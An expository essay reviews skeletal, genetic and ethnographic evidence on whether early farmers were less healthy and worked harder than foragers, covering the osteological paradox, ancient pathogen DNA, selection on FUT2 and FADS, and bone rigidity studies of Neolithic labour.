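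Researchers can test whether people with a lesion died younger than people without it. They use the ages at death in a cemetery to estimate what share of each group was still alive at each age. Among Ancestral Puebloans, in the American Southwest, O'Donnell and Moes found that people with enamel defects on their canine teeth had a higher risk of death. This suggests that the defects mark people who remained frail, or whose early hardship did lasting damage.

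It is an advance, but it answers a narrower question than whether farming lowered welfare. The people who survived with lesions in villages A and B might all have been weak as adults and died early. Researchers would then correctly find that lesions went with frailty in both villages. B would still have four times as many lesions because more of its sick children lived.

A lesion does not mean the same thing everywhere. McFadden and colleagues describe a study of children from medieval Ireland in which those with more skeletal markers had survived longer. Combining markers into a single score has not solved this problem. The first skeletal frailty index, tested on medieval Londoners, used 13 markers and added one point for each sign of frailty. Later work found that adults with the highest scores and adults with the lowest both had a higher risk of death, probably because some people without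 lesions had died too fast to develop them. A newer method counts only the markers associated with early death at the site being studied. It measures frailty better at that site, but each cemetery can be scored on different markers, which makes the method little use for comparing foragers with farmers.

Separating active from healed lesions helps more. In medieval London, people whose new bone was still forming when they died had shorter lives than their peers, while people with healed new bone had longer ones. A similar study of porous skull lesions also found a higher risk of death among people with active lesions.

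*Frailty and survival in the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Wissler and DeWitte, 2023) examined the shin bones of 369 people from a collection in Cleveland, Ohio, with recorded ages at death. During the outbreak, people with active lesions had more than twice the risk of death of the comparison group. The influenza often killed within days, probably too fast to have caused the lesions, so many of these people must already have been unwell. Contemporaries, however, had described the pandemic's young victims as healthy.

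An increase in healed lesions among early farmers might even be a good sign, because it could mean that more people recovered, but an increase in active lesions is much harder to interpret that way. Some kinds of lesion can't be clearly classed as healed or active, and a comparison that combines the two may mix recovery with decline.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what children's skeletons can add. McFadden and colleagues recommend studying them as children who did not survive, which avoids confusing being sick with having recovered. Anderson and colleagues stress that buried children are a poor guide to the health of the living children around them, because every child in a cemetery died in childhood. Older adults are a better guide to the health of their living peers. Child burials are good evidence of what was wrong with the children who died, and adult bones are good evidence of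 what the survivors had been through, so both are needed to tell a village like B from one like C.

### Testing the methods on an invented cemetery

Nobody can check conclusions about health drawn from skeletons in a real cemetery, because the health of the living population is unknown. In *Known unknowns and the osteological paradox*, Anderson and DeWitte (2025) therefore simulated a population whose health they had set themselves. It contained 1,000 people, any of whom could develop an unspecified lesion between birth and the age of ten. The lesion was harmless in one version of the simulation and was associated with double the risk of death in the other. Anderson and DeWitte then ran the standard survival analysis on the resulting cemetery.

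When the lesion was harmless, the analysis made it look protective. A child who dies at one has had little time to develop a lesion, while a child who reaches ten has lived through the whole period in which lesions form. The group without lesions therefore includes more early deaths, and the group with lesions seems to live longer. When the lesion was associated with double the risk of death, the same bias hid part of the added risk in early life.

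The analysis gave accurate results once it excluded everyone who had died at an age when lesions were still forming. This raises a doubt about the Irish finding. Older children had also had more years to develop markers, so some of their apparent resilience could come from the method.

McFadden and colleagues want researchers to run many more such simulations, varying factors that excavation cannot reveal, such as how much people differed in frailty or how fast lesions healed. If every plausible setting leads to the same interpretation of a cemetery, the paradox does not undermine that interpretation, but if a small change reverses it, researchers cannot settle the question from the bones. McFadden and colleagues also ask for several rival models of each case, because a simulation can test only the possibilities built into it.

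### Skull lesions in living people

Doctors rarely report porous skull lesions, so archaeologists had interpreted them for decades while knowing little about what they indicate in living people. Anderson and colleagues looked for the lesions in the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of about 17,000 in the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane get 62% of their calories from starchy crops and most of the rest from fishing, hunting and bought food. Infections are common, and nearly a quarter of Tsimane die in childhood.

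Researchers examined CT scans of the skulls of 375 adults aged 39 to 87 and found lesions on the vault in 46 people and in the eye sockets in 23. Only five people had both. These are minimum figures because the scanner could not detect the finest holes. The lesions had probably formed in childhood, decades earlier. The researchers compared them with medical records and blood tests from the years before the scans.

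People with eye-socket lesions showed signs of a worn immune system, with about 31% fewer B cells, which make antibodies, and about half as many unused helper T cells, which the body keeps for new infections. However, only seven of the 196 people with these detailed blood counts had eye-socket lesions, so both estimates are very uncertain. The true shortfall in B cells could be anywhere from 1% to 52%. The estimated risk of tuberculosis was 2.4 times as high in people with these lesions, but this is based on four cases and is compatible with no added risk. Neither kind of lesion clearly predicted other respiratory infections.

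Eye-socket lesions were also rarer at older ages, perhaps because people who had them died earlier or because some lesions healed completely. Vault lesions, by contrast, showed no clear relation to age, infection or immune cells. They were more common in men, for unknown reasons.

Neither kind of lesion was associated with low haemoglobin in the adults Anderson and colleagues tested. An anaemic infant can have normal haemoglobin 50 years later, so a press release reproduced in ClassiCult's *Skull lesions in ancient forager-farmers likely indicate compromised immune systems* goes too far in presenting this result as evidence against anaemia in infancy. One person in the sample had normal haemoglobin as an adult despite having the expanded marrow that doctors treat as a sure sign of severe childhood anaemia. The team said explicitly that they could not rule out childhood anaemia as a cause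 of the lesions. They rejected only the practice of using the lesions to diagnose anaemia in adults.

The study does not directly show whether farmers were sicker than foragers, because the Tsimane live by both farming and foraging and there was no comparison group. It does give some reason to treat eye-socket lesions, but not vault lesions, as a sign of lasting poor health, even among people hardy enough to have reached 40. Surveys therefore have weak grounds for adding the two together or treating both as a measure of iron in the diet.

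### Which markers still support a decline

Tooth decay is the best supported of the changes, but it shows the least about overall health. People rarely need to survive a dangerous illness to develop it, so the osteological paradox affects it less than the other markers, and its cause is well understood. Where decay rose sharply among adults of similar ages, people were almost certainly eating more starch or sugar, and many had painful teeth and abscesses. Their dental health was worse, but someone with bad teeth could still be well fed and otherwise healthy.

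New bone on the shafts of long bones moderately supports the claim that infection increased. The support is stronger where the lesions were active at death, or where they became several times more common, as at Dickson Mounds. Parasites found in mummies and faeces also suggest that infection increased, and this evidence doesn't depend on who lived long enough for their bones to react.

Enamel defects are good evidence that particular children went through serious hardship, and in several populations those children died younger. The defects are weaker evidence that hardship became more common, because a rise in defects could mean either that more children fell ill or that more sick children survived. The increases can be small enough for better survival to explain them.

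Among lesions on bones and teeth, porous skull lesions have lost the most value as evidence about health. A large increase in these lesions, particularly in the eye sockets, still suggests more childhood illness, but it no longer shows that cereals made farmers anaemic.

Together, the markers make it likely that infection and childhood illness became more common in many farming communities, especially where large settlements depended on a single staple crop. They cannot show how much health declined on average, or that a child born in a typical early farming village was less likely to reach adulthood than a child born to foragers.

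## Infectious disease and genetic adaptation

Roughened shin bones and porous skulls suggest that infection became more common in many farming communities, but they seldom show which disease was responsible. Microbial DNA in old teeth and bones sometimes does, and changes in human genes hint at diseases that left no DNA. This evidence supports the view that farming eventually brought more infection, but much of the increase may have come thousands of years after farming began. Measles is far younger than farming, and plague killed foragers too.

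### Waste, crowding and herds

Foragers who move camp every few weeks leave their faeces and rubbish behind, but villagers live beside theirs, so worm eggs and gut bacteria get back into their food and water. Stored grain attracts rodents, which bring other diseases. Coughs and lice reach more people in crowded houses, and a microbe can spread for longer in a larger village before it runs out of people to infect. Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022), in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, link the growth of settlements in Neolithic and Bronze Age Eurasia to waste and dirty water, which would have helped microbes move between people and animals.

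Herding adds zoonoses, diseases that people catch from animals. Foragers catch them from game too, but herders live among their animals, milk them and help them give birth. Brucellosis, for example, makes sheep, goats and cattle miscarry. People readily catch it from infected milk or contact with the dead fetus or placenta, according to Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues (2025), in *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts*. The overall change is usually called the first epidemiological transition, which *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes as a sharp increase in infectious disease beginning in the Neolithic.

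Evidence from the Americas can help separate the effects of crowding on disease from those of keeping herds. People there domesticated guinea pigs, llamas and alpacas, but Collen and colleagues know of no major human disease that came from these animals. Yet bone lesions from infection became much more common among the maize farmers at Dickson Mounds, who kept no herds. If that increase was real, settled life, crowding or a poor diet must have been enough to cause it.

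### Why measles needed cities

A crowd disease is an infection that can persist only in a large population. Measles, the standard example, is brief and leaves survivors immune for life, so an outbreak soon runs out of people to infect. *Measles on the Edge* explains that another outbreak can start only after enough children without immunity have been born. If the last patient recovers before then, the virus disappears until someone brings it back.

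The critical community size is the population above which an infection usually survives these lulls. For measles, the statistician M. S. Bartlett put it at 300,000 to 400,000 people, according to *Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes*. *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* (Clark and Sinn, 2026) gives about 250,000 to 500,000.

By a rough calculation, a village of 500 people is far too small to keep measles circulating. Someone with measles typically infects the next person about two weeks later, so the virus needs at least one new case every fortnight. Over the long run, a settled population can't have more cases than births, because each person catches measles only once. At 45 births a year per 1,000 people, a village of 500 has fewer than one birth a fortnight, while a population of 300,000 has about 520. The virus needs such a large margin because measles comes in sharp waves, and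 between them cases fall far below the average.

Early farming villages typically held a few hundred people, and the largest a few thousand. Measles could have persisted by passing back and forth between neighbouring villages, but only if hundreds of thousands of villagers were in regular contact on foot. *An Unusual and Fast Disappearing Opportunity* quotes the epidemiologist Francis Black, who thought that small groups on a mainland could be as isolated from one another as islanders.

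Black suggested that measles first became established in Mesopotamia as the region's population grew between 4000 and 2000 BC. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* points out a further difficulty for a new disease, which first sweeps through a population in which nobody is immune and then has to survive an unusually deep lull, with hardly anyone left to infect. The critical community size doesn't account for this lull because it describes an infection that is already established.

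Genetic evidence suggests an even later date. The closest relative of measles is rinderpest, a cattle disease. Researchers use the number of genetic differences between the two viruses, and the rate at which such differences build up, to estimate when they separated. *Origin of measles virus* (Furuse, Suzuki and Oshitani, 2010) dates the separation to the eleventh or twelfth century AD. Clark and Sinn cite a newer estimate of around the sixth century BC. These dates are more than 1,500 years apart, so neither deserves much confidence as a precise figure. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* also allows that people may have caught the virus before it separated from rinderpest.

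Farmers had already kept cattle for thousands of years before any of these dates. For this reason, Tournier (2020) objects in *Pandemic Legion History More Complex than Previously Thought* to lists that attribute measles and smallpox to the Neolithic, both of which probably emerged much later. Measles was a consequence of the cities that farming eventually fed, and it did not affect the first farmers.

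### The survey of 1,313 ancient Eurasians

Diseases can persist in small groups if they stay in the body for years or survive in animals, lice or soil. Ancient DNA can reveal some of them, because researchers who sequence a tooth or bone to study a person's ancestry also pick up DNA from microbes. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched such data from 1,313 people who lived over the last 37,000 years. They compared the fragments with known microbial genomes and kept those with the chemical damage typical of old DNA. This gave 5,486 matches, 3,384 of them to species that can cause human disease. Many of these species also live harmlessly in the mouth or in soil, so the total is not a count of sick people.

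Foragers carried infections too. One who lived in Russia about 11,000 years ago apparently carried the bacteria that cause diphtheria, along with *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers. Another, in Siberia, had hepatitis B nearly 10,000 years ago. Hepatitis B can persist in a small group because most people who catch it as babies stay infected.

In the survey by Sikora and colleagues, zoonotic microbes first appear about 6,500 years ago and peak about 5,000 years ago. They attribute this to the spread of livestock, and later to migrations by herders from the Eurasian steppe. Microbes that people catch mainly from one another were present earlier but became more common only from about 2,500 years ago. Louse-borne relapsing fever, which can kill 10% to 40% of its victims, first appears in a Neolithic farmer in Denmark about 5,500 years ago.

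These dates fit poorly with the claim that growing crops brought the first farmers more infection. Farming began in Southwest Asia more than 11,000 years ago and reached Europe between 9,000 and 8,000 years ago. Taken literally, the survey implies that Europeans farmed for at least 1,500 years without catching any zoonosis it could detect. Perhaps herds mattered more than crops, and became a serious source of disease only when people kept more animals or relied on them more heavily.

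But the survey must have missed earlier cases. Its method works best for microbes that are plentiful in the blood at death. Teeth preserve these better than other remains do, but about 86% of the samples came from the dense bone around the inner ear. The team found no tuberculosis in the samples and could not reliably identify brucellosis. Blevins and colleagues describe the genome of a brucellosis bacterium from a sheep that lived in Anatolia about 8,000 years ago. Genetic dating suggests that the sheep and cattle forms of the disease separated about 10,000 years ago, as herding intensified in Southwest Asia. Herders were therefore exposed to an infectious livestock disease at least 1,500 years before the first zoonosis the survey detected.

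Small samples can also miss infections that were present. If 3% of people died with a detectable infection, roughly the survey's overall rate for plague, a set of 50 skeletons would include no cases about 22% of the time. Sikora and colleagues accept that people probably caught zoonoses before 6,500 years ago, so that date is best read as the latest time by which such infections had begun.

Animal remains might show which pathogens early herds carried, but they are hard to use because people slaughtered most animals before disease killed them and often cooked the meat on the bone. In *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA*, Runge, Light-Maka and colleagues (2026) tested 346 bones and teeth and found traces of 29 species of bacteria that can cause disease. Their oldest site dates from about 6,600 years ago, much too late to show what the first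 herds carried.

Some of the early zoonoses also infected people who did not farm. A Danish forager who lived about 6,400 years ago apparently had a gut infection that people catch from undercooked meat, including wild boar and deer. One of the three oldest plague cases in the survey comes from Lake Baikal in Siberia, where people were still foragers.

The survey's largest gap is RNA viruses, which it could not detect because RNA breaks down much faster than DNA. These include measles, influenza, and two major causes of vomiting and diarrhoea, norovirus and rotavirus. The survey therefore underestimates how much infection people suffered. Sikora and colleagues reasonably expect that RNA viruses caught from animals spread at about the same time as the infections they detected, because the same conditions favour both, but they could not test this.

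### Plague and tuberculosis

In *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (2024), Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues sequenced DNA from 108 people in Scandinavian tombs. Most were farmers who lived between about 5,200 and 4,900 years ago. At least 17% of the sample had plague, which spread through the community in three episodes within about 120 years. Early plague bacteria lacked a gene that helps plague survive in fleas, the usual carriers in later epidemics, so people may have caught it through food or by breathing it in.

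The infections coincide with the Neolithic decline, an apparent fall in population across much of northern Europe. Some researchers attribute the decline to plague and others to a crisis in farming. The evidence from the tombs makes plague a plausible cause, but the tombs probably held only part of the population, and a high infection rate in one district doesn't show what caused a decline across a continent. Some sceptics thought early plague might have resembled mild food poisoning.

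Evidence from Siberia makes it hard to believe that early plague was mild, but it also weakens the link between plague and farming. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues, 2026) reports plague in 18 of 46 foragers from four cemeteries. They hunted and fished, and their only domestic animals were dogs. At the largest cemetery, family relationships and radiocarbon dates suggest that the victims died within a single generation. Many were children, and more than half of the graves held several people. Marmots still carry plague in the region, so hunters could have caught it from them and passed it to their families.

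The infection rate was 39% among foragers near Lake Baikal and 17% among farmers in Scandinavia. This difference does not show that foragers had more plague, because some of the Siberian graves probably held victims of outbreaks, while the Scandinavian tombs held people who died over several generations. The Siberian cases show that plague could cause deadly epidemics without farms, herds or dense villages. Farming may still have made epidemics more frequent, but researchers have tested too few foragers to compare them with farmers.

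The origin of tuberculosis is less certain. Tournier argues that it infected people before farming began. Later reviews by Collen and colleagues and by Blevins and colleagues favour genetic estimates within the last 6,000 years or so. These estimates date the ancestor of the sequenced strains, but an older form could have died out. Tuberculosis can lie dormant in the body for decades, so it can persist without cities. It does not depend on cattle either, because people in South America caught a form of it from seals or sea lions long before Europeans arrived.

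### What a rising gene variant can reveal

A gene variant is one of several versions of the same piece of DNA, and its frequency is its share of all the copies in a population. If people with the variant survive more often or have more children, its frequency rises. Suppose that each copy gives its carrier an advantage of *s* in the number of surviving children. The odds of the variant, meaning its frequency divided by that of the alternative, then grow as follows:

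odds after *n* generations = starting odds × (1 + *s*)ⁿ

A genetic variant with a 2% selective advantage that starts at a frequency of 10% reaches about 45% after 100 generations, or nearly 3,000 years, which is too slow for anyone alive at the time to have noticed. Researchers can follow such a rise directly in ancient DNA. If the variant protects against a specific disease, it can be evidence of an infection that left no trace in the bones.

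Migration and chance can also change a variant's frequency, and chance has a larger effect in small populations. Poor data can create a false signal too. Blevins and colleagues describe a study that found several immune variants apparently linked to survival of the Black Death. A reanalysis of the most prominent variant corrected for uneven DNA quality and found no evidence that its frequency had changed.

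### A variant that blocks stomach viruses

The FUT2 gene encodes an enzyme that places certain sugars on the lining of the gut. Norovirus and rotavirus use these sugars to infect cells. People who inherit a broken version of the gene from both parents lack the sugars. Nordgren, Ågren and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Selection of a Virus-Protective FUT2 Variant Following the Transition to Agriculture*, tested how this affects infection in miniature gut tissue grown from the cells of three people. One broken copy gave no protection, but in tissue with two broken copies, norovirus could not multiply and rotavirus multiplied much less.

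The team then traced the broken version through 4,343 ancient European genomes. It was almost absent before 8,000 years ago but had reached 37% by 6,000 years ago. Migration, rather than a response to village life, explains most of this rise. Farmers from Anatolia already carried the broken version at a frequency of about 31%, and they largely replaced foragers who hardly carried it. The evidence for natural selection in Europe concerns only a later rise, from 31% to 39% over about 100 generations.

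Nordgren and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a rise this large less than 1% of the time. They treat the starting frequency of 31% as exact, but it comes from only 30 people, and the true frequency could have been between 18% and 51%. The farmers may have arrived with the variant already at 39%. But mixing with local foragers should have made the variant rarer, and it became more common. Selection is therefore likely but not firmly established, and nobody knows how the variant first became common in Anatolia.

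In East Asia, a different FUT2 variant protects people against the same viruses and has reached a frequency of about 40%. But it began to spread only around 2,000 years ago, some 6,000 years after farming began in the region. If crowded farming villages had been enough to favour the variant, it should have spread much sooner. Nordgren and colleagues suggest that trade along the Silk Road may have brought new viruses, which would make long-distance contact as important as farming.

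### Milk, starch and fat

Lactase persistence, which lets adults digest milk, is the best-known adaptation to a farming diet, but selection for it in Europe was strongest thousands of years after people began milking animals. One proposed explanation is that milk gives most adults without the trait no more than a stomach upset, but diarrhoea can kill someone already starving or ill.

Saliva contains amylase, an enzyme that starts to break down starch. People differ in how many copies of its gene they carry, and more copies generally produce more of the enzyme. The average number of copies in Europe seems to have risen since farming began. But foragers already had extra copies, so farming probably favoured an existing ability.

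The FADS genes help the body make long-chain fatty acids, which it needs for the brain and other tissues. Fish and meat supply these ready-made, while people who live mainly on plants must make more of their own. In *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, Mies and Mathieson (2026) studied Neolithic people who had inherited about 80% of their DNA from Anatolian farmers and 20% from European foragers. They looked for selection by finding places in the genome where one group's contribution was unusually large.

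People had inherited the farmers' version of the FADS region more often than expected. The result held across several methods and in a second set of genomes, with weaker support in a third. One variant in the region became 23 percentage points more common, while the shift in ancestry there would account for only about 3 points. This large difference is quite convincing evidence of adaptation to diet.

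Evidence of Neolithic adaptation to disease is weaker. Earlier studies had found unusually high forager ancestry in a cluster of immune genes called the HLA region, which suggested that local foragers had passed on resistance to local diseases. Mies and Mathieson found that the size of this excess depended on the method used. The excess was also large in people with little forager ancestry, who lived too soon after farmers and foragers mixed for selection to have had much effect. They conclude that the methods were probably estimating ancestry incorrectly in this region.

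Other genetic signs of disease appear later. A variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis became much rarer in Europe after the Bronze Age. De Angelis, Fehren Schmitz and Amorim (2026), in *Temporal shifts in polygenic traits track major epidemics in Western Eurasia*, calculated genetic scores for susceptibility to infection in thousands of ancient people. The scores shifted around the time of two plagues in the Roman and early Byzantine periods and of early medieval measles outbreaks. This is weak evidence about the first farmers. The study is a preprint, and it put everyone who lived between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago into one group, which could hide a change early in that period. The variants it used also explain less than 2% of the differences in such traits among living people.

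### Harm, relief or dependence

If the FUT2 variant spread because it prevented deaths from stomach viruses, then people without it were dying of them. But its rise from 31% to 39% doesn't require many deaths. Only people with two copies were protected, and they would have needed only about 1% more surviving children than everyone else. Because the protection was incomplete, stomach viruses may have killed far more people than this difference suggests, but the gene frequencies don't show whether they did.

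Genetic evidence of selection can show that some farmers survived better than their neighbours, but not that farmers as a group did worse than foragers. A variant can spread even in a thriving population if its carriers have more children. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, for example, might have spread because milk kept people alive in famines or because it helped well-fed mothers have larger families.

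The same rise can also help later generations, as more people inherit protection. For FUT2 this happened slowly. Protection requires two copies of the variant, so about 10% of people would have been protected when its frequency was 31%, and about 15% when it reached 39% after 100 generations. People who carry the variant today also have a higher risk of gallstones and duodenal ulcers. Even where protection spread more widely, it did so because people without the protective variant died early or had fewer children, so good health among later farmers would not show that the first farmers had been healthy.

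Adaptation to the farming diet might also have made people more dependent on it. Lactase persistence and extra amylase copies made milk and starch more useful, but they did not stop anyone from living on meat, fish and nuts. The FADS variant is a better candidate, because it suits a plant-based diet and may be a disadvantage on a diet rich in fish. Researchers have not shown that this disadvantage would have been large enough to matter to people considering giving up farming. Selection on lactase persistence came too late to explain why early farmers kept farming. By the time it was strongest, most Europeans had depended on crops and herds for well over a hundred generations.

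## How hard early farmers worked

Diamond listed harder labour among the harms of farming, along with poor food and infection. Anthropologists can time the work of living foragers and farmers, but they have to study the first farmers' work through skeletons, which are better evidence of how forcefully people used their limbs than of how many hours they worked. European skeletons suggest that farming women did very heavy work with their arms and that people travelled less on foot as they settled down. It is much less certain whether farmers worked longer hours overall than foragers.

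### How work shapes a bone

When muscles and body weight repeatedly bend or twist a limb bone, the body strengthens it by adding bone, mostly on the outside and mostly during growth. Researchers therefore treat the shaft as an engineer would treat a beam, and calculate from its cross-section how well it would resist bending and twisting. For a solid round shaft of radius *r*, the usual measure is:

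*J* = π*r*⁴ / 2

Because *J* rises with the fourth power of the radius, a shaft that is 10% wider is 46% more rigid. The shape of the cross-section also gives a clue to the direction of the load. For example, running bends the shin mainly from front to back, and runners tend to have shins that are more oval in section. Researchers also adjust *J* for body size, since a heavy person loads the leg bones more just by walking.

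Tennis players provide good evidence that the method works. The bones of their racket arm become stronger than those of the other arm, although both arms have the same genes and diet. But *J* doesn't show which task strengthened a bone, or whether the work was a few hours of hard effort or a longer day of moderate effort. An adult's bones also partly reflect childhood work.

Joint wear is harder to interpret because osteoarthritis, in which cartilage breaks down and the bone beneath it changes, also becomes more common with age. Injury and inheritance contribute to it too. The ridges where muscles attach to bone are probably the least reliable evidence, because they are also more pronounced in older and bigger people.

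Years of kneeling or squatting can also reshape joints. These changes are fairly good evidence of posture, but people kneel and squat for many reasons. Schrader, in *A Bioarchaeological Approach to Everyday Life*, notes that Nubians today squat to cook and plant seeds, but also to drink tea and watch football.

### Kneeling at the quern

The best-known skeletal evidence of farm work comes from Abu Hureyra, a village on the Euphrates in northern Syria where people first foraged and later grew cereals. They ground grain on saddle querns, stone slabs on the floor. The grinder knelt with her toes tucked under her feet and pushed a smaller stone back and forth with both hands. In *The Eloquent Bones of Abu Hureyra*, Molleson (1994) attributed changes in women's toes, knees and lower backs to this work.

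Many older adults there, particularly women, had severely arthritic big toes, according to the University of Hawaii course page *Southwest Asia*. Many people, including some younger ones, had big toes that bent upwards. The sample was 87 adults, including 44 women and 27 men, according to student notes on Molleson's article published by Knowt. That is a small sample for deposits that built up over about 3,000 years.

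In *The Ordinary Neolithic People of Abu Hureyra*, Molleson (2016) describes a burial pit where the men had a notch in the kneecap, which she associates with squatting, and the women had an extra joint surface at the base of the big toe from kneeling. She also reports that each household seems to have had its own quern, so grinding is a likely reason for the kneeling, though women might also have knelt to weave or cook. One young woman had both features, perhaps because she also pounded grain in a mortar, so the notch is not a reliable sign of a man's work.

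The remains from Abu Hureyra cannot show whether farming increased this strain, because excavators found only isolated fragments of human bone from the earlier foraging settlement, with no toes or knees to compare with those of the farmers. The foragers also ate many kinds of wild seed and may have knelt to grind some of them.

### The arms of farming women

*Prehistoric women's manual labor exceeded that of athletes* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2017) compares the bones of women from farming communities in central Europe with those of living women, including rowers, footballers and endurance runners. The controls were women who exercised for recreation but had never played competitive sport. The table shows each group's average bone rigidity, scaled so that the controls score 100.

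| Group | Right upper arm | Shin |
|---|---|---|
| Neolithic farmers | 137 | 104 |
| Bronze Age farmers | 135 | 94 |
| Iron Age farmers | 151 | 101 |
| Early medieval farmers | 97 | 92 |
| Living rowers | 123 | 107 |
| Living footballers | 110 | 123 |
| Living runners | 131 | 137 |
| Living controls | 100 | 100 |

Neolithic women's right arms were on average 37% more rigid than the controls' and 12% more rigid than those of the rowers, who trained for up to 21 hours a week. The Neolithic women's shins were about as rigid as the controls'. This suggests that they did strenuous work with their arms but did not often run or travel long distances.

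Grinding grain is a plausible cause of Neolithic women's arm strength. Observers of recent communities found that women could spend about five hours a day, or 35 hours a week, grinding at a saddle quern, well over the time the rowers spent training. Neolithic women probably also dug, hoed, harvested and looked after animals. The rotary quern, which has a turning upper stone, cut the time needed to grind each kilogram of grain by about three-quarters. It came into use in the Iron Age, yet Iron Age women had the strongest right arms of all. Perhaps the new querns spread slowly, or other tasks mattered as much as grinding. Arm strength was much lower in the early Middle Ages, but that average comes from only seven women.

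The comparison with athletes is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. Neolithic women's arms were clearly stronger than the footballers' on both sides, but clearly stronger than the rowers' only on the left, and not clearly stronger than the runners' on either side. The runners' right arms were also slightly more rigid on average than the rowers', even though running puts little load on the arms. This may be due to chance or other exercise, but it is a reason not to treat *J* as a direct measure of arm work.

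A more serious limitation is that the study included no forager women. It shows that farming women worked hard with their arms by modern standards, but not that they worked harder than the foraging women before them.

### Did arm work increase with farming?

Studies that do include foragers disagree. Macintosh and colleagues cite earlier research which found that European women's upper arm bones changed most when farming and querns arrived, while men's had changed most before then, as hunting methods changed. This fits the view that farming gave women a new kind of heavy work.

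In the central Mediterranean, however, people's upper arm bones changed little when farming arrived. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, examined 481 of these bones from Italy and the surrounding islands. Farming reached the region about 8,100 years ago, but the thickness of the bones stayed fairly stable until about 6,500 years ago and then fell sharply. The difference between men's left and right arms peaked between 6,500 and 5,500 years ago, while women's arms showed no such change. If this reflects a sharper division of labour, it developed more than 1,500 years after the first farmers arrived. There are few early skeletons, so a modest early change could have gone unnoticed.

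Results from the Americas are also mixed. In some places women's arms became stronger as people relied more on native seed crops. But *The evolutionary basis of elevated testosterone in women with polycystic ovary syndrome*, a review that covers women's strength in past populations, reports that on the coast of Georgia, in the south-eastern United States, young women from the farming period had weaker bones on nearly every measure than young women from before it. The effect of growing crops on women's arms evidently varied, and probably depended a great deal on the tools people used to prepare the crop and the work that farming replaced.

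### Weaker legs and healthier joints

Leg bones provide more consistent evidence. Temple, Zariņa and colleagues (2026), in *Biomechanical evidence for occupational specialization in Mesolithic-Neolithic hunter-gatherers from Zvejnieki, Latvia*, report that the thigh bones of European men and women became less rigid between the Early Upper Palaeolithic and the Neolithic. The most likely explanation is that people travelled less, including over rough ground, as they settled down.

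Settling down did not require farming, though. Foragers who relied heavily on fish buried their dead at Zvejnieki, a lakeside cemetery, for several thousand years. The thigh bones found there were about as weak as those of Neolithic farmers elsewhere in Europe. Temple and colleagues attribute this to the flat land and to plentiful food near the lake, which made long journeys unnecessary.

Farming did not immediately make men sedentary. Early farming men in central Europe had shins about as strong as those of living male cross-country runners. Average shin strength fell to that of inactive modern men only by about 385 BC, some 5,000 years after farming began in the region. Weaker legs do not in themselves mean lower welfare, since men may have been glad to walk less to find food.

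Some evidence from joints contradicts the claim that farmers worked harder. In the lecture *Health during the Neolithic* (2021), Rogers says osteoarthritis was more common among foragers than among farmers. He suggests that farmers either did lighter work or died younger, before their joints wore out. He favours lighter work because skeletons became more slender over the last 12,000 years.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because people who walked less would be expected to have slender leg bones however hard the women worked at a quern. To tell whether lighter work or shorter lives explain a lower rate of joint disease, researchers need to compare foragers and farmers who died at similar ages, one joint at a time. Knee disease could fall while elbow disease rose in the same village, and a single rate for the whole skeleton would hide both changes.

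### Women, men and children

Arm bones and teeth are both signs that the first farmers of central Europe divided work by sex. At Vedrovice and Nitra, two early farming cemeteries, a quarter of the people had worn their teeth by using them as tools, and most of these were women. *Divergence in Male and Female Manipulative Behaviors with the Intensification of Metallurgy* suggests that they were working plant fibres into cord or rope. Mourners buried pottery more often with women and, at one site in Germany, arrowheads more often with men. Grave goods are weaker evidence than worn teeth because they show what mourners thought suitable for a burial, which may differ from the work the dead person had done.

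Direct comparisons of men's and women's bones can also mislead. Among living people, men's shins are more rigid than women's, both in runners and in those who do little sport. Comparing prehistoric women only with prehistoric men could therefore make an ordinary sex difference look like evidence that women did lighter work. Macintosh and colleagues compared prehistoric women with living women instead to avoid this problem.

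Division of labour existed before farming. At Zvejnieki, foraging men buried with animal-tooth pendants had eaten more meat from land animals than other men had, and their right arms were shaped differently. Temple and colleagues infer that some families specialised in certain kinds of work. Farming seems to have changed which tasks were the most strenuous and who did them, at least in parts of Europe.

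Children's work is the hardest to detect. Evidence from early farming sites in Germany suggests that young people herded animals more often than they tended crops, and that some boys spent long periods away from the village. The Çatalhöyük Research Project's *Çatalhöyük 1998 Archive Report* (1998) describes an eight-year-old from a large Neolithic settlement in Turkey whose toe joints had adapted to kneeling. The excavators thought that the child often sat cross-legged or back on the heels, so the toe joints may reflect how the child sat rather than hours spent grinding grain.

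### Hours of work among living people

Time studies can measure working hours directly, which bones cannot. Lee estimated that the Ju/'hoansi, whom he called the !Kung, spent roughly 12 to 19 hours a week getting food. Sahlins generalised from a few such reports that foragers worked two to four hours a day. Critics replied that these figures left out much of the work, because many wild foods take a long time to prepare back at camp. When Lee later added toolmaking and housework, his total came to a little over 40 hours a week.

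Counting all kinds of work gives similar totals elsewhere. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) used records from eight small societies in which researchers had visited people at random times and noted what they were doing. Work included preparing food, housework and childcare. Men who produced nothing for sale worked about 45 to 47 hours a week, and women about 53. The Efe of central Africa, the only foragers of the eight, worked the second-fewest hours even when the comparison included 14 industrialised countries. The Efe result supports a modest version of Sahlins's claim, but it is based on 43 people from one society.

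Comparisons between societies also mix the effects of farming with those of climate, customs and trade. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) avoided much of this problem in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta hunter-gatherers* by comparing ten camps of one people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. Four times a day, they recorded what everyone in a camp was doing, for a total of 10,706 observations of 359 people. Adults spent about 29% of daylight working outside the camp, 24% on chores, 12% on childcare and 35% at leisure.

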